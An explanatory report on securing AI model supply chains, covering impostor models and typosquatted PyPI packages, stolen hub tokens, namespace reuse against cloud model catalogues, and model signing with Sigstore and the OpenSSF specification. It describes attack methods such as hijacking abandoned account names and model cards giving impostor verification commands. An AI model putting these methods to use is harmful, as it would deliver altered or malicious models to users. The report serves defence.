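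Some impostors use correctly spelt names. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes organizations that borrowed the names of well-known companies, such as "facebook-llama", and offered models containing code that ran when they were loaded. A reader who knows that Facebook's parent company makes Llama may find that name reassuring. Looking for the badge and the web address would help the reader spot such an impostor, even though proofreading the name would not.

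### Impostor packages

To run a model, the research group also needs software, which it would normally install from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python packages. Hugging Face's badge doesn't apply to a PyPI package with a similar name. PyPI has its own ways to show that some details of a project are confirmed.

PyPI names also give the user less to check than model addresses do. *TypoSmart* (2025), which presents a detector for lookalike names, compares the naming systems of several collections. A model's address includes both publisher and model, as in google-bert/bert-base-uncased, while a PyPI package has a single name, as in requests. The command that installs a package doesn't include its publisher's name. PyPI had about 619,000 packages in January 2025, and anyone can register almost any unused name.

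Attackers took advantage of this when DeepSeek became famous. On 29 January 2025, nine days after the company released its R1 model, someone uploaded two packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, found that they collected information about the user's computer and its environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords and access tokens. PyPI's administrators removed the packages within about an hour of receiving the report, but by then people and automated tools had downloaded them 222 times.

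In May 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found three PyPI packages that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services. One was called "aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk", after the Chinese name of Alibaba's cloud business. The packages had no useful function and loaded a bundled pickle model file containing code that gathered details of the user's machine and Git settings. They were online for less than a day and had about 1,600 downloads. Checking Alibaba's accounts on model hubs would not have exposed the packages, because they were distributed through PyPI.

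Attackers can now also use names that don't resemble any real package. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) identified 104 names that all five models it tested had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, the JavaScript equivalent. Registering one such name could therefore affect users of several different assistants.

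An attacker could register only some of the 104 names. Socket, a security company that reviewed an earlier version of the npm list, concluded that an outsider could register 12 of them. Four others belonged to a reserved group that only the developers of Ember, a web framework, can add to. Reserved groups work much like namespaces on a model hub and protect users only if the developer registers the group before an attacker does.

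The safest place to get a package's name is the developer's own installation instructions. The group can then record the package's hash and run pip, Python's package installer, with `--require-hashes`, which makes pip reject any file that doesn't match. As with model weights, this ensures that the group keeps installing the package it first chose, even if that package is bad.

### Stolen tokens

The environment variables that the fake DeepSeek packages collected could also include a Hugging Face access token, which Hugging Face's client software reads from a variable called HF_TOKEN. A token is a string that lets a program act for a user without a password, and some tokens allow writing as well as reading. If the victim works for a model developer, a thief with a write token may be able to replace files in the developer's real repositories. Two-factor authentication doesn't prevent this,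 because tokens are meant to let software work without a person present.

Developers also leak tokens by accident, usually by leaving them in code they publish. In late 2023 Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face and found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organization's repositories. Lasso could have altered Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom, three of the best-known open models of the time. It warned the owners, and several of the large companies revoked their tokens the same day.

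Checking for a verified account does not detect altered weights uploaded with a stolen token, because they appear under the right name and beside a genuine badge. The only visible change on the organization's page is a new commit in the history. A careful reader may notice it, but developers also update their repositories for ordinary reasons. Pinning an earlier commit or comparing the files with an older copy still protects users. So does checking a signature, provided the stolen token doesn't give access to the signing key.

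### Names that change hands

An attacker can also get a trusted name without stealing anything. Saraf and Balassiano found that after an organization deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. They call this attack model namespace reuse. Scripts may still use the old address, and once the new owner recreates the repository, those scripts download the new owner's files.

How the attack looks to users depends on how the developer gave up the account name. If the developer deletes the account without moving its models, downloads fail with an error until the attacker recreates the model. An unexplained recovery is therefore a warning sign, though people are more likely to be relieved than suspicious. If the developer first transfers the models to another account, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Scripts keep working,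 so nobody has a reason to update them. When an attacker later registers the old name and creates a model with the same name, the redirect stops and the scripts fetch the attacker's version without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the reuse of abandoned Hugging Face account names on two commercial services. Vertex AI, Google's platform for running AI models, offered Hugging Face models from a catalogue and put a green check mark beside those that Google had verified as deployable. The mark concerned technical compatibility, and some of the marked models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model with hidden code and deployed it through the catalogue. The code let them run commands remotely on the machine that ran the model, although Google had confined the code to a container with limited access. The same method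 worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the customer's endpoint, a possible first step into the rest of the customer's systems. They removed the hidden code after each test.

The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to model names an attacker could register. Some of the names were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a search of the main program would miss them. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily and blocking models whose original account had disappeared. The wider risk still existed when the researchers published their findings in September.

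The new owner has no claim to the old organization's domain, so in principle the badge would expose them. But people look at the badge once, when they choose a model, and then run the script for years. Transformers requests a model by name and accepts what the hub returns without checking for a badge. Someone who picks a model from a cloud provider's catalogue may never see the Hugging Face page.

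Pinning works much better here. If the research group has recorded a commit hash, the download will fail because an attacker's new repository won't contain that commit. The attacker could make the download succeed by restoring the original history, but the group would then receive the original files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning for this reason. They also suggest scanning important models and keeping copies in private storage, and searching code for references to names that outsiders could claim.

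A script can reach a stranger's account even when its author never meant to use the hub. In Transformers, `from_pretrained` accepts either a local folder or a name on the hub. Suppose a member of the research group writes `from_pretrained("models/qwen-tuned")` to load a private version from a folder. If a colleague runs the script on a machine without that folder, the library looks on Hugging Face for a repository called "qwen-tuned" under the account "models", and whoever owns that account can supply one. Checkmarx, which makes security tools for programmers, calls this model confusion and found popular code samples from large technology firms that were open to it. Advice to use verified accounts doesn't help, because the colleague doesn't know that an account is involved. The group can avoid the problem by setting `local_files_only=True`, which stops the library from contacting the hub.

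### Genuine developers without a badge

The rule also produces false alarms. Because the badge comes with a paid plan, a university laboratory or a small nonprofit may publish real and useful models without one. Large developers can lack it too. *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen" (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)* is a GitHub request from the user myazid for Hugging Face to give Qwen a badge. It has no visible date, but it mentions Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024. Qwen therefore apparently had no badge at some point after that, when its models were already among the most popular in the world. Nothing suggests that myazid works for Alibaba, and the text still contains an unfilled placeholder for the number of downloads, so this was probably a well-meaning user who wanted the same reassurance as the research group.

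If an account has no badge, the best evidence of its owner is a link from a site the developer certainly controls. Qwen's Hugging Face page accurately describes the account as the organization of the model family built by Alibaba Cloud, but an impostor could paste the same sentence and link to the same websites, as the fake Privacy Filter did with OpenAI's PDF. The research group should instead start at Alibaba Cloud's website, find Qwen's pages from there, and follow their link to the hub.

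Asking the developer also works. In *Verifying the legitimacy of the vercel-labs GitHub organization*, a user of the web company Vercel asked on its forum whether an account without a badge was really Vercel's. The user had already found several company blog posts that linked to the account, which was good evidence. A reply confirmed that Vercel owned it.

Either method identifies the account the developer uses, but neither can show whether the developer or someone with a stolen token uploaded the latest files.

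## Proven signer: model signing with Sigstore and the OpenSSF specification

A digital signature can expose altered weights that a thief uploads with a stolen Hugging Face token, because the token doesn't let the thief sign as the developer. A signer is "proven" when the signature is valid and the downloader knows, from a source other than the download, that the key or login behind it belongs to the developer. Software can check that the signature is valid, but downloaders have to find out for themselves whose login to expect, which causes most of the difficulties with model signing.

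Model signing attaches one signature to a list of checksums covering all of a model's files. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed the common tool for it, a Python library called model-signing, with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for open-source software security. OpenSSF launched version 1.0 in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), published that June, presents the signature format as a standard that other software can follow. Version 1.1.1 of the library came out in October 2025.

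### How the library signs a model

The signer runs `model_signing sign` on the model's folder. The library hashes every file, using SHA-256 unless the signer picks BLAKE2 or BLAKE3. It can also split large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hash them in parallel, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation. The resulting list of file paths and hashes is the manifest.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes how the library then puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files. It puts the statement and its signature into a DSSE envelope, and the envelope into a Sigstore bundle, a text file that also contains what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. The library saves the bundle separately from the model, usually as model.sig, so signing doesn't alter the weights.

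A single signature over the whole list protects against an attacker mixing files from different versions. If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the tokenizer from one version with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Under OMS, that combination would not match any list the developer signed.

To verify a model, the library checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on the user's disk and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest. For a toy model whose only file contains the word "hello", it would hash that file and compare the result with the file's entry in the manifest.

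| What happens after signing | Signed manifest | User's disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2cf24dba… | 2cf24dba… | Passes |
| Someone changes the word to "Hello" | 2cf24dba… | 185f8db3… | Fails |
| Someone deletes the file | 2cf24dba… | No file | Fails |
| Someone adds a second file | No entry for it | An extra hash | Fails by default |
| Someone edits a file that the signer chose to ignore | Name on the ignore list | Not hashed | Passes |

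Unlike `hf cache verify`, the library rejects added files by default, so it would stop the attack that relies on an extra model.safetensors. Version 1.1.0 added the `--ignore_unsigned_files` option, which allows added files. This is useful for people who keep their own notes beside a model, but it also lets that attack succeed again.

Ignored files are a weaker spot, because the signer decides what to leave out. The library skips Git's own files by default, and the example in its documentation also skips README.md. This lets a developer correct the model card without signing the model again, but it also lets an attacker rewrite the card without invalidating the signature. The fake Privacy Filter infected its victims through instructions on its card. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the library's change notes, the signature has included the list of ignored files since version 1.1.0, and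 the library skips them automatically during verification. To see which files a signature doesn't cover, a user has to open model.sig.

According to the same notes, when a signature failed in version 1.0, the command-line tool also printed that verification had passed and returned the code for success. A script that relied on that code would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this fault. The research group can guard against similar faults by deliberately changing a file and confirming that the check fails.

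### Signing without a long-lived key

With an ordinary key pair, the developer has to keep the private key secret for years and get the public key to every user. If a thief copies the private key, the developer has to distribute a new public key and convince users that the announcement isn't itself an attack. Google (2025) argues that the average developer would not want to manage keys this way. It recommends Sigstore as the default, a free public service that lets people sign with a login identity instead of a long-lived key.

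Suppose an employee at IBM, which develops the Granite open models, starts signing a model at 14:00. The library opens a browser window, and the employee logs in through an identity provider, a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft that confirms who holds an account. The provider issues a token that names the account. The library generates a new key pair in the computer's memory and sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.

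Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the public key to the account and the provider. It also records the certificate in a public log. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes, according to Evertrust, which sells certificate-management software.

At 14:03 the library signs the manifest with the private key. It sends the signature, the certificate and a hash of what it signed, but not the model, to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. Rekor returns proof that the entry is in the log. The library also gets a signed record of the time. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that Rekor used to supply this record itself, but in version 2 a separate timestamp service does. The library then discards the private key, which it never wrote to disk or sent to Sigstore.

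When someone checks the model a year later, the certificate will have long expired, but the recorded time will still show that the signature existed at 14:03, while the certificate was valid. If a thief somehow recovered the private key at 15:00, any signature made with it would have a recorded time after the certificate expired, and verification would fail.

All this depends on Rekor keeping an honest record. Rekor is a transparency log, which means that people can add entries to it but nobody can quietly remove one. It arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, whose final combined hash is called the root. With four entries whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

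H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) ),

where H is the hash function. To prove that *c* is in the log, Rekor only has to supply *d* and the combined hash H(*a*, *b*). The user's software combines *c* with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and compares the answer with the root that Rekor has signed. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs only about 30.

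If Rekor's operators deleted or changed an old entry, the root would no longer be consistent with earlier ones, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could prove it. Operators could still try to show different versions of the log to different users. To detect this, independent monitors compare the roots they have received.

Users also need the genuine public keys of Fulcio and Rekor. Five keyholders from different companies and universities control how Sigstore distributes these keys, and they keep their own keys offline. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, three of the five must sign before anyone can add a new top-level key.

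### Keys and certificates that last

OMS also allows three older ways of signing. They use the same manifest and bundle formats, but the user has to obtain something different beforehand.

| Method | What the user needs in advance | If a thief gets the means to sign | Public record of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The public key | Thief can sign until users drop the key | None |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate | Thief can sign until users drop the certificate | None |
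| Company certificate | The company's root certificate | Company can replace the signing key and keep the root | None |
| Sigstore login | The account name and its provider | Thief can sign until the owner recovers the account | Fulcio's log and Rekor |

A bare key has no name attached. A self-signed certificate includes a name, but the signer chooses it, so an attacker can write "IBM". Neither identifies the signer until the user has confirmed through another channel that it is genuine. A company certificate makes this easier to manage because one root certificate can certify many signing keys, so the company can change its signing key without asking every user to fetch something new.

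NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, using the certificate method. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that a user verifies a model by downloading NVIDIA's public certificate and running `model_signing verify certificate`. The certificate comes from the same catalogue service as the models, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change.

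Long-lived keys still have advantages. The signer can keep the private key in a hardware device that never releases it, and can sign without an outside service. Sigstore also permanently publishes the signer's account name, often an email address, though companies can avoid this by running a private copy of Sigstore. A developer with a good security team could reasonably choose a key in hardware, but Sigstore is probably safer for a small laboratory, where the private key might otherwise stay on someone's laptop for years.

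On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said that the US post-quantum cryptography standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. OMS doesn't tie signatures to one algorithm, so developers could switch to a post-quantum one. However, version 1.1.1 of the library documents only elliptic-curve keys, and Sigstore's own services would also have to change.

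### Checking a Granite model

The research group can try the Sigstore method on one of IBM's Granite models. The command below, with its options reordered, comes from IBM's *Signature verification*, which warns that model signing is still an experimental feature. The group first downloads the whole repository with Git, including the large files. Without them, the folder will contain short pointers in place of the weights, and the hashes won't match.

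```
model_signing verify sigstore . \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider "$IBM_LOGIN" \
  --ignore-paths .gitattributes \
  --ignore-paths .git \
  --signature model.sig
```

`$IBM_LOGIN` stands for the full web address of IBM's login service, sigstore.verify.ibm.com/oauth2. The word "sigstore" selects the method, and the dot after it means the current folder. The two "ignore" options exclude Git's records, which differ from one computer to another.

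The library reads the certificate from model.sig. It checks that Fulcio signed the certificate, and that the certificate names Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the account and IBM's login service as the provider. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the manifest, and confirms that the signature is in the log and that the recorded time falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Finally, it hashes every file in the folder, which takes nearly all the verification time, and compares the results with the manifest.

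If the check passes, someone who could log in as Granite.Preview@ibm.com signed exactly these files. The group didn't have to trust Hugging Face, the network or the person who supplied the copy, so the check works just as well on files from a mirror. A quantized version would need its own signature.

A failed check may have a harmless cause. By default, the library rejects symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face's cache is full of them. The `--local-dir` option in Hugging Face's client downloads the model to an ordinary folder instead, but the client also leaves a hidden folder of its own records there, which the library may report as unsigned files. The capitalization of the account name can also cause trouble. IBM's explanatory text writes the name in lower case, but its command uses capitals, so it is safest to copy the name from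 the command.

### An impostor with a valid signature

An impostor could download a Granite model, edit one fact in its weights, as Mithril did with PoisonGPT, and upload the result under a similar name. The impostor could then try three ways to make the copy look signed.

| What the impostor uploads with the altered weights | Why IBM's command rejects it |
|---|---|
| IBM's own model.sig | The altered weights don't match the manifest |
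| IBM's model.sig, with the new hashes written into the manifest | The signature doesn't match the edited manifest |
| A new model.sig, signed with the impostor's own login | The certificate names the wrong account |

In the last case, the impostor can open a free account, perhaps granite-release@example.com, and sign the altered model with it, because Fulcio issues certificates to anyone who can log in with a provider it accepts. The certificate is real, the signature is valid, and Rekor has an entry for it. The check fails only because IBM's command specifies Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the signer.

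An impostor would supply a different command. The model card could have a security section that explains how to install the library and gives a verification command containing the impostor's own address. Users who ran it would see a genuine message that verification had succeeded, and they might trust the altered model more than an unsigned one because they had checked it.

A developer can sign a model with the default settings, but verification has no defaults because, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, there are no sensible ones. The user has to state whose signature to expect. A command that accepted any valid signature would be easier to use, but it would also accept an impostor's.

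The user also has to name the provider, because an account name is only as reliable as the company that confirmed it. If the command specified only an email address, an attacker could look for a provider that doesn't check carefully who owns an address. Sigstore advises anyone setting verification rules to ask how each provider verifies identities and recovers stolen accounts.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has users decide whether they trust an identity before they check the signature. This is the right order, because people who check the signature first and look at the name afterwards are likely to accept whatever name appears.

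### Where the expected identity comes from

Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* acknowledges that users have to know the signer's identity beforehand. It recommends that projects publish the identity where people can easily find it and only trusted people can change it. The Python Software Foundation, for example, publishes a table of signed releases of CPython, the standard version of Python, with the release manager's email address and identity provider for each.

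Sigstore also suggests telling users about signing in the project's README, with a link to the details. On a model hub, this is risky because the README is in the same repository as the weights. Anyone who takes over the account can replace the weights, the signature and the link. IBM's own website is a better source, as it would be for checksums.

Sometimes users can work out the identity themselves. Many projects sign automatically with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build and release steps, and the certificate then gives the address of the project's GitHub workflow as the identity. In an example from Sigstore, a user checks a Java package called ristretto by telling the software to accept any identity that begins with the address of the repository leplusorg/ristretto. The pattern has to include the slash after the account name, because one that ended at "leplusorg" would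 also accept a stranger's account called leplusorg2. The user also has to know that leplusorg is the right account, which is the same problem that downloaders face with names on a model hub.

The group only has to find a signer's identity once, since Granite.Preview@ibm.com can sign any number of models. The group can put that address in its installation script, and the script will reject a later version that someone else has signed.

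The script will also reject a genuine release if the developer starts signing with a different account. This is more likely when the account belongs to an individual, who may leave the company, than when it belongs to a role, as IBM's appears to. Users will then be tempted to take the new identity from the latest model card, which an attacker could have edited. They should go back to the developer's website instead.

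If the developer hasn't published an identity, the group can look at who signed the earlier releases. If the same name appears over several years, that is some evidence that the same people are still in charge, though it doesn't establish who they are.

### What the log adds

A thief who copies a developer's private key can secretly sign an altered model, and the developer may not find out until somebody notices the model. With Sigstore, the user's software rejects any signature that isn't in Sigstore's public log, so the thief has to create a permanent public entry under the developer's name to fool anyone.

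The entry is useful only if somebody looks for it. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, warns that an entry in the log isn't necessarily trustworthy, since someone may have made it with a stolen identity. Trail of Bits helped prepare a program called rekor-monitor for wide use. The program checks the log for new entries under a given identity and confirms that old entries are intact. In December 2025, developers still had to set it up themselves. Sigstore had no equivalent of GopherWatch, a service for the Go programming language that alerts people when a new version of a package appears.

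The developer has to do most of this monitoring. IBM knows which models its staff signed and when, so it can recognize an entry that shouldn't exist. The research group can see that Granite.Preview@ibm.com signed something on Tuesday, but it can't tell whether IBM authorized it. Fulcio's operators don't watch for misuse either. Casual searches have also become harder because the second version of Rekor dropped the search index, which Sigstore plans to replace with a separate service.

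Even a careful developer will find a false log entry only after the thief has made it, and the model that users download in the meantime will pass the check. The group can reduce this risk by waiting a few days before installing a new release, but waiting helps only if the developer watches the log and would announce a problem promptly. The group may want to ask whether the developer does both.

The log also limits the damage from a break-in at Sigstore. An attacker who controlled Fulcio could issue a certificate in IBM's name without logging in as IBM. But users' software requires the certificate to be in the public log, so IBM would have the same chance to notice it. Sigstore's keyholders could then withdraw trust from the compromised service.

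### Stolen logins and compromised pipelines

According to Sigstore, a valid signature establishes that someone logged in to the named account, with the named provider, at the recorded time. It doesn't establish that this person had any right to the account. A thief who can log in as Granite.Preview@ibm.com can therefore sign an altered model, and IBM's own verification command will accept it.

This thief needs more than a Hugging Face token, which gives no access to IBM's login service. But an attacker who took over an employee's laptop might get both the token and access to the login service. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication on every account that signs, but it can't enforce this because the login standard it relies on provides no way to check for it. The research group can't check either.

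After a theft, IBM can recover the account and stop new signatures, but the thief's signatures remain valid because the log shows that the thief signed before the certificate expired. To block the altered files, IBM would have to publish their hashes, and users would have to add them to a list of files to reject. People who never saw the announcement would still accept the altered model.

An attacker may not need a login to get altered weights signed. Large developers often release models through a pipeline, a series of programs that collect, test, sign and upload the files. If an attacker can change the weights before the signing step, the pipeline will sign the altered version under the correct identity. The signature can only reveal changes made after signing. NVIDIA, for instance, signs models as part of publishing them in its catalogue, so its signatures can't reveal changes made earlier,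 in training or in storage.

The log may not help either. The developer can spot an extra entry if the attacker makes the pipeline run an extra release. But if the attacker swaps the weights in a planned release, the log will show one new signature, just as the developer expects. To catch this, the developer has to compare the signed hashes with hashes that it recorded when training finished and stored on a system the attacker couldn't reach.

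Developers can also make such an attack harder by limiting who can start the release process. PyPI's *Security model* warns package developers that signing doesn't replace basic precautions like this one. Another option is to publish a signed record of how a model was built, called SLSA provenance. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a GitHub post about the library, ralphbean notes that such a record can use the same kind of statement and bundle as an OMS signature. The record could show, for example, that the weights came from an unexpected source, unless the attacker also controlled the program that writes it.

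### Old versions and missing signatures

A signature stays valid when a model becomes out of date. Say a developer signs a model in August, finds a dangerous mistake in its tokenizer, and releases a signed correction in October. In December, an attacker who controls a mirror gives the research group the August files with the August signature. Every hash matches, the signer's identity is correct, and the group installs the faulty version, believing it is the latest.

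The attacker hasn't changed or forged anything. VirtusLab's *Signing and Verifying Artifacts*, a guide for software engineers, explains that a signer approves a particular hash, and that any limit on where the approval applies has to be in the signed content or in the rules the user enforces. A version number on the download page doesn't count, because the attacker can write it. The same weakness would let an attacker substitute one signed model for another. IBM's command specifies who signed the files but not which Granite model the group wanted, so a different model signed by the same account would presumably pass.

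The group can catch an old version by checking the time in the signature. A model that supposedly came out in October should not have a signature from August. The group can also get the current version's commit hash directly from the developer's repository and check that the files belong to it. Sigstore protects against attackers who supply out-of-date keys for Fulcio and Rekor, but this protection doesn't extend to the models that people sign.

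The simplest way to defeat a signature is to delete it. An attacker who takes over IBM's account can upload altered weights and remove model.sig. Anyone who runs IBM's verification command will then get an error because the file is missing. But someone who has never used the command will see an ordinary repository, and software that doesn't look for a signature will load the model. Even a user who notices that the signature is missing may assume IBM forgot to sign this release, particularly as IBM describes signing as experimental.

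Gaynor's *Signatures are like backups* compares signatures to backups, which are worth having only if somebody can restore from them. Similarly, a signature protects only the people who verify it. To catch a deleted signature, the research group has to decide in advance not to run a Granite model without a valid signature from IBM, and to treat a missing signature file as a failure.

Software can apply this rule more reliably than people can. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that automatically checks model signatures on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. An administrator sets the expected identity once, and colleagues who start a model later don't have to remember the command. A group with a single machine could instead use a short script that runs the check and loads the model only if it passes.

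## Who signs and who checks: adoption and cost

A signature stops an attack only if the developer has published it and a person or program checks it. For most of Hugging Face's history, few developers signed anything. Signing has since become easier, and some publishers now do it routinely, but checking is still mostly manual.

### Signed commits

Before OMS, people could sign their Git commits on Hugging Face. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues copied the histories of 63,182 model repositories in August 2022 and found signed commits in 132 of them, or 0.21%. Of the 199 verified organizations they counted, only two had a repository with a signed commit.

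Users don't seem to have asked for signatures either. Almost all of the 12 people interviewed for the same study, who had reused models from the hub, said popularity helped them choose a model, while three raised security or privacy risks.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries of ordinary software. It counted the signatures on what projects with at least five versions published in 2023.

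| Collection | What people sign | Policy | Signed | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged from 2018, dropped in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Git commits | None stated | 0.1% | 23.9% |

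On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and the site marked 296 of those signatures as valid. The others were not necessarily forged, since a signature would also lack the site's "verified" label if the signer had never uploaded a public key. The researchers could only record whether the label appeared, because Hugging Face did not publish the keys it collected and declined their request for access. Users also had to rely on the label unless the signer had published the key elsewhere, and the label offers no protection against an intruder who controls the hub.

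Policy appeared to affect signing more than news of attacks did. Signing on PyPI fell after the site stopped encouraging it in 2018, but Schorlemmer and colleagues found no discernible rise in any of the four collections after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks on record. The comparison depends on people using the four collections in similar ways. Companies that publish Java libraries may differ from students who upload models, so a signing requirement might not produce Maven's figures on a model hub.

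A signed commit also establishes less than an OMS signature. Git signs the commit's text, which identifies every file in that version through a chain of hashes, so the signature technically covers the weights. But Schorlemmer and colleagues treat it as covering only the changes in that commit, which is closer to what the signer usually means. Someone who corrects a typo in the README and signs the commit probably hasn't checked the weights that a colleague added, unsigned, a month earlier. An OMS signer approves a list of files as one release. Users can check that signature on a plain folder from any source, while checking a commit signature requires the repository's Git records.

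Some commit signatures don't involve a personal key. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits, mostly from outside model hubs. Half of all commit authors had only signatures that a platform such as GitHub had made for them, and just 0.74% had signed with a key of their own. GitHub automatically signs edits that people make in a web browser. Such a signature shows that the edit went through GitHub, but someone who had stolen the author's password would get one too.

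### Who signs in 2026

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a publisher that signs routinely. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge, and NVIDIA's command-line client lists which models have a signed version.

One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signed it as the publisher, so a valid signature shows that these are the files NVIDIA released. Users still have to trust NVIDIA that the files match Meta's. The signing policy covers only the NGC catalogue. NVIDIA has also released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and these may not be signed. NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which would combine a leading signer with the largest hub, but Huang did not mention signing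 in his announcement.

IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, signs a container image of a Granite 3.1 model in its own registry and gives users a command for checking it.

It is unconfirmed whether Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Meta, OpenAI, Google or Mistral sign their open models. Meta has included a checksum file with its own Llama downloads, and Qwen's use of ModelScope gives users a second place to look for hashes, but neither is a signature. Google helped create the signing library, but that doesn't establish that it signs its own open models.

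Some indirect evidence suggests that signing is still unusual. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on altered templates, the files that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model. Stopping this attack requires signing the whole release, not just the weights. The paper calls that practice rare on open model hubs, but this is only a rough guide because it isn't based on a survey of developers.

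For a particular model, the research group can look for a signature file, such as model.sig, in the repository and for the signer's identity on the developer's website.

### What software checks by default

People usually load a model by giving their software its name, such as Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B. The name doesn't specify a signer, which OMS verification requires. Transformers, vLLM (which serves language models to many users) and Ollama (which runs them on personal computers) therefore couldn't check a signature from the name alone. Each would need a list of trusted signers from its makers or its user. It is unconfirmed whether any of these programs, or Hugging Face itself, verifies model signatures by default.

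The group can test whether its software checks signatures by copying a signed Granite model into a separate folder, changing one weight and loading the model in the usual way. If the model loads without an error, the software isn't checking the signature.

Developers of the signing tools have wanted automatic checks for years. In 2023 Google was already working towards building verification into the functions that load a model and adding a badge for signed models on hubs. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which introduced version 1.0 of the signing library in 2025, says the designers intended hubs and machine-learning frameworks to integrate the library. But in July 2026, Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* still described enforcement during download as manual.

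NVIDIA's NIM software, which packages models so they are ready to run, automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums but leaves the signature check to the user. According to NVIDIA's instructions, the user has to find the 64-character ID of the model's configuration and use it to look up a version tag inside the container. The user then downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately and runs the verification command. A security team could automate this, but most other users will probably skip it.

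Large installations that run on Kubernetes can check the signature on a container image before starting it, but the model usually arrives later. Kliukovkin examined KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes. KServe fetches models from Hugging Face after the cluster has approved the container image, so the image check doesn't cover the weights.

Sigstore's tool for checking models on Kubernetes fills part of this gap. Sigstore introduced it as alpha software, and it acts only on programs whose settings include a particular label. If the label is missing, the model starts unchecked. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's own downloader, which has access to every byte it fetches. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

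### The cost of checking a large model

Verifying a signature takes very little time, but the software first has to hash the whole model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. This delay matters little to someone who installs a model once, but a company that starts new copies all day incurs it each time.

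Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, because the processor would otherwise be waiting for the network. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards can add as much as 53%, because all the files have to be read from disk again. The research group could therefore check every new download with almost no delay if its software supported hashing during the download.

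A check at download doesn't detect later changes to the files on disk. CoSAI recommends also verifying a model just before loading it into memory, but the time this takes becomes a problem. OpenAI's older GPT2-XL model, with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash, according to Gan and Ghodsi. At that rate, the 56 gigabytes of Qwen3.8-27B would take almost three minutes, and a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about an hour and forty minutes.

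The Sentry system hashes a model's weights on the graphics processor (GPU), after they have been loaded there to run. Some systems load weights straight from storage into the GPU's memory, so a conventional check would require sending them through the main processor.

Ordinary SHA-256 can't use a GPU's ability to run thousands of small calculations at once. Sentry instead builds a Merkle tree, hashing blocks of 8,192 bytes in parallel and then combining the hashes in pairs. GPT2-XL has about a million such blocks.

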